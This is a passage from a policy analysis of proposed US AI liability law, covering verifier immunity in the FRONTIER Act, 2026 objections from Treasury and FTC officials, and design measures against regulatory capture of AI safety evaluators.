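Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves instead of being licensed, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

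Anthropic said the preemption clause in its draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Companies often offer lawmakers draft language, and this alone isn't capture. But a self-certified evaluator would be a very weak basis for taking away the hospital's right to sue.

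### Immunity for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the sponsors' June draft already included such protection. The July bill would make a licensed verifier immune from every federal and state claim over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. The verifier must have intended a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that would very probably do more harm than good. The injured person must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand documents until the court has had a chance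 to dismiss the case. A verifier that complied with the Act and the regulator's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

The hospital in the example release could not sue the verifier over ruined equipment and records even if the verifier had taken a bribe to approve the model, because the exception doesn't cover property. The family of a patient who died during the shutdown could sue, but would have to describe the bribe before seeing any of the verifier's files.

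Supporters can argue that few firms would verify without this protection. Suppose a verifier charges $5 million a year and courts would make it pay a tenth of the damages. Its expected liability for the example release would be up to $2 million a year, or 40% of its fee, and a catastrophe would leave it owing $1 billion. Insurers may not want to cover that. The protection would also leave the hospital little worse off, because it could still sue the developer, which has far more money.

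Critics can answer that accounting firms audit large companies even though investors sometimes sue them for carelessness. Limited liability also protects a verifier's owners, who can lose only what they put into the business. Without immunity, large firms with a lot to lose would be the most likely to stay away, while small firms with few assets might still apply. Immunity would attract better-funded verifiers but take away one of their reasons to be careful.

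Liability might not change a verifier's behavior much. Suppose $200,000 of extra testing would find a flaw that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a $10 billion catastrophe. Fixing the flaw would be worth $10 million a year to the public. But if the law capped the verifier's liability at $50 million, ten times its fee, the testing would reduce its expected liability by only $50,000 a year. Frequent rechecks of its work would give it a stronger incentive, because it could lose its license before any disaster happened.

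The clause is therefore defensible in the FRONTIER Act, although the exception should cover property and gross carelessness. It would be much harder to defend in a safe harbor, where a verifier's approval would also protect the developer. The hospital could then have nobody to sue over a careless approval.

### The objections of September 2026

On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He told CNBC much the same the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him mocking labs that warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world but "want the government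 to give us a liability shield".

Bessent seems to have treated two separate requests as one. A few days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and the waiver would not have stopped the hospital from suing. FedScoop also pointed to OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill, but the company had since disavowed the shield. Still, Bessent's reasoning applies more directly to a safe harbor from injury lawsuits than to the waiver he was attacking.

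He also used the term "regulatory capture" at the hearing to make a separate point. He wanted more open-source models built in the United States and said that capture by the large labs would stop innovation.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objected the same day to companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said at Georgetown University that they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competition, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His objection is close to Stigler's theory, but it did not concern lawsuits by injured people.

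The companies argued that the danger justified cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's plan and told Fortune that it would be "insane not to adjust" how companies and governments work. Their request may have been broader than Amodei's word "narrow" suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

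Ferguson's worry applies poorly to the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. King thinks the bill may exempt too many others, since a start-up could spend more than $10 billion on AI and still avoid those duties because it has little revenue. The worry applies better to a safe harbor, because the largest companies could most easily afford the approval.

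### Designing against capture

The best evidence for any safeguard concerns who chooses the verifier. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

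These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. It is also easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgment about catastrophic risk. But an AI regulator could assign verifiers from a licensed pool, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and have a second team repeat the attacks on the misuse filter.

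Publishing decisions would let outsiders look for patterns. Carpenter could link FDA's deadlines to safety problems only because the approval dates and later warnings were public. An AI regulator should publish each approval with its date, its reasons and any objections from its own staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they thought too broad in verifiers' reports. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

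Rotation would stop a verifier from growing too comfortable with a client. American law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to step aside after five years. In a market with few verifiers, rotating the lead assessor is more practical than rotating whole firms, since each new firm would need months to learn how a developer works.

Current drafts let developers appeal but offer little to anyone who thinks an approval was too lenient. The Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model. The hospital would have trouble challenging an approval before the attack, because it would be only one of thousands of possible victims and federal courts usually require a more definite injury. Many states fund an office that represents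 customers when a utility asks to raise its rates. A similar office could appeal approvals on behalf of people who don't yet know that a model will harm them.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad approval lasts. If immunity under a plan with no real requirements is worth $23 million a year more to a developer than immunity under a strict one, a six-month approval of the weak plan is worth about $11.5 million more. But the developer would apply for renewal every six months, and its staff and the regulator's would get to know each other well, so different reviewers should handle each renewal.

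Allowing lawsuits may be the strongest check on capture, because jurors hear only one case and developers cannot offer them jobs. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX did not stop victims' families from suing, and in 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of people killed in the second crash. Lawsuits can also bring out documents that a regulator never asked for, although companies often settle on confidential terms before that happens.

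Even partial liability would make capture less profitable. If the law halved damages in the example release instead of abolishing them, an approver that demanded nothing would be worth $7 million a year more to the developer than a strict one, compared with $23 million under immunity. A statute could also withdraw the protection when the approver wasn't independent, for instance if the verifier earned more than a set share of its income from the developer. Developers would then have a reason to choose a clearly independent verifier.
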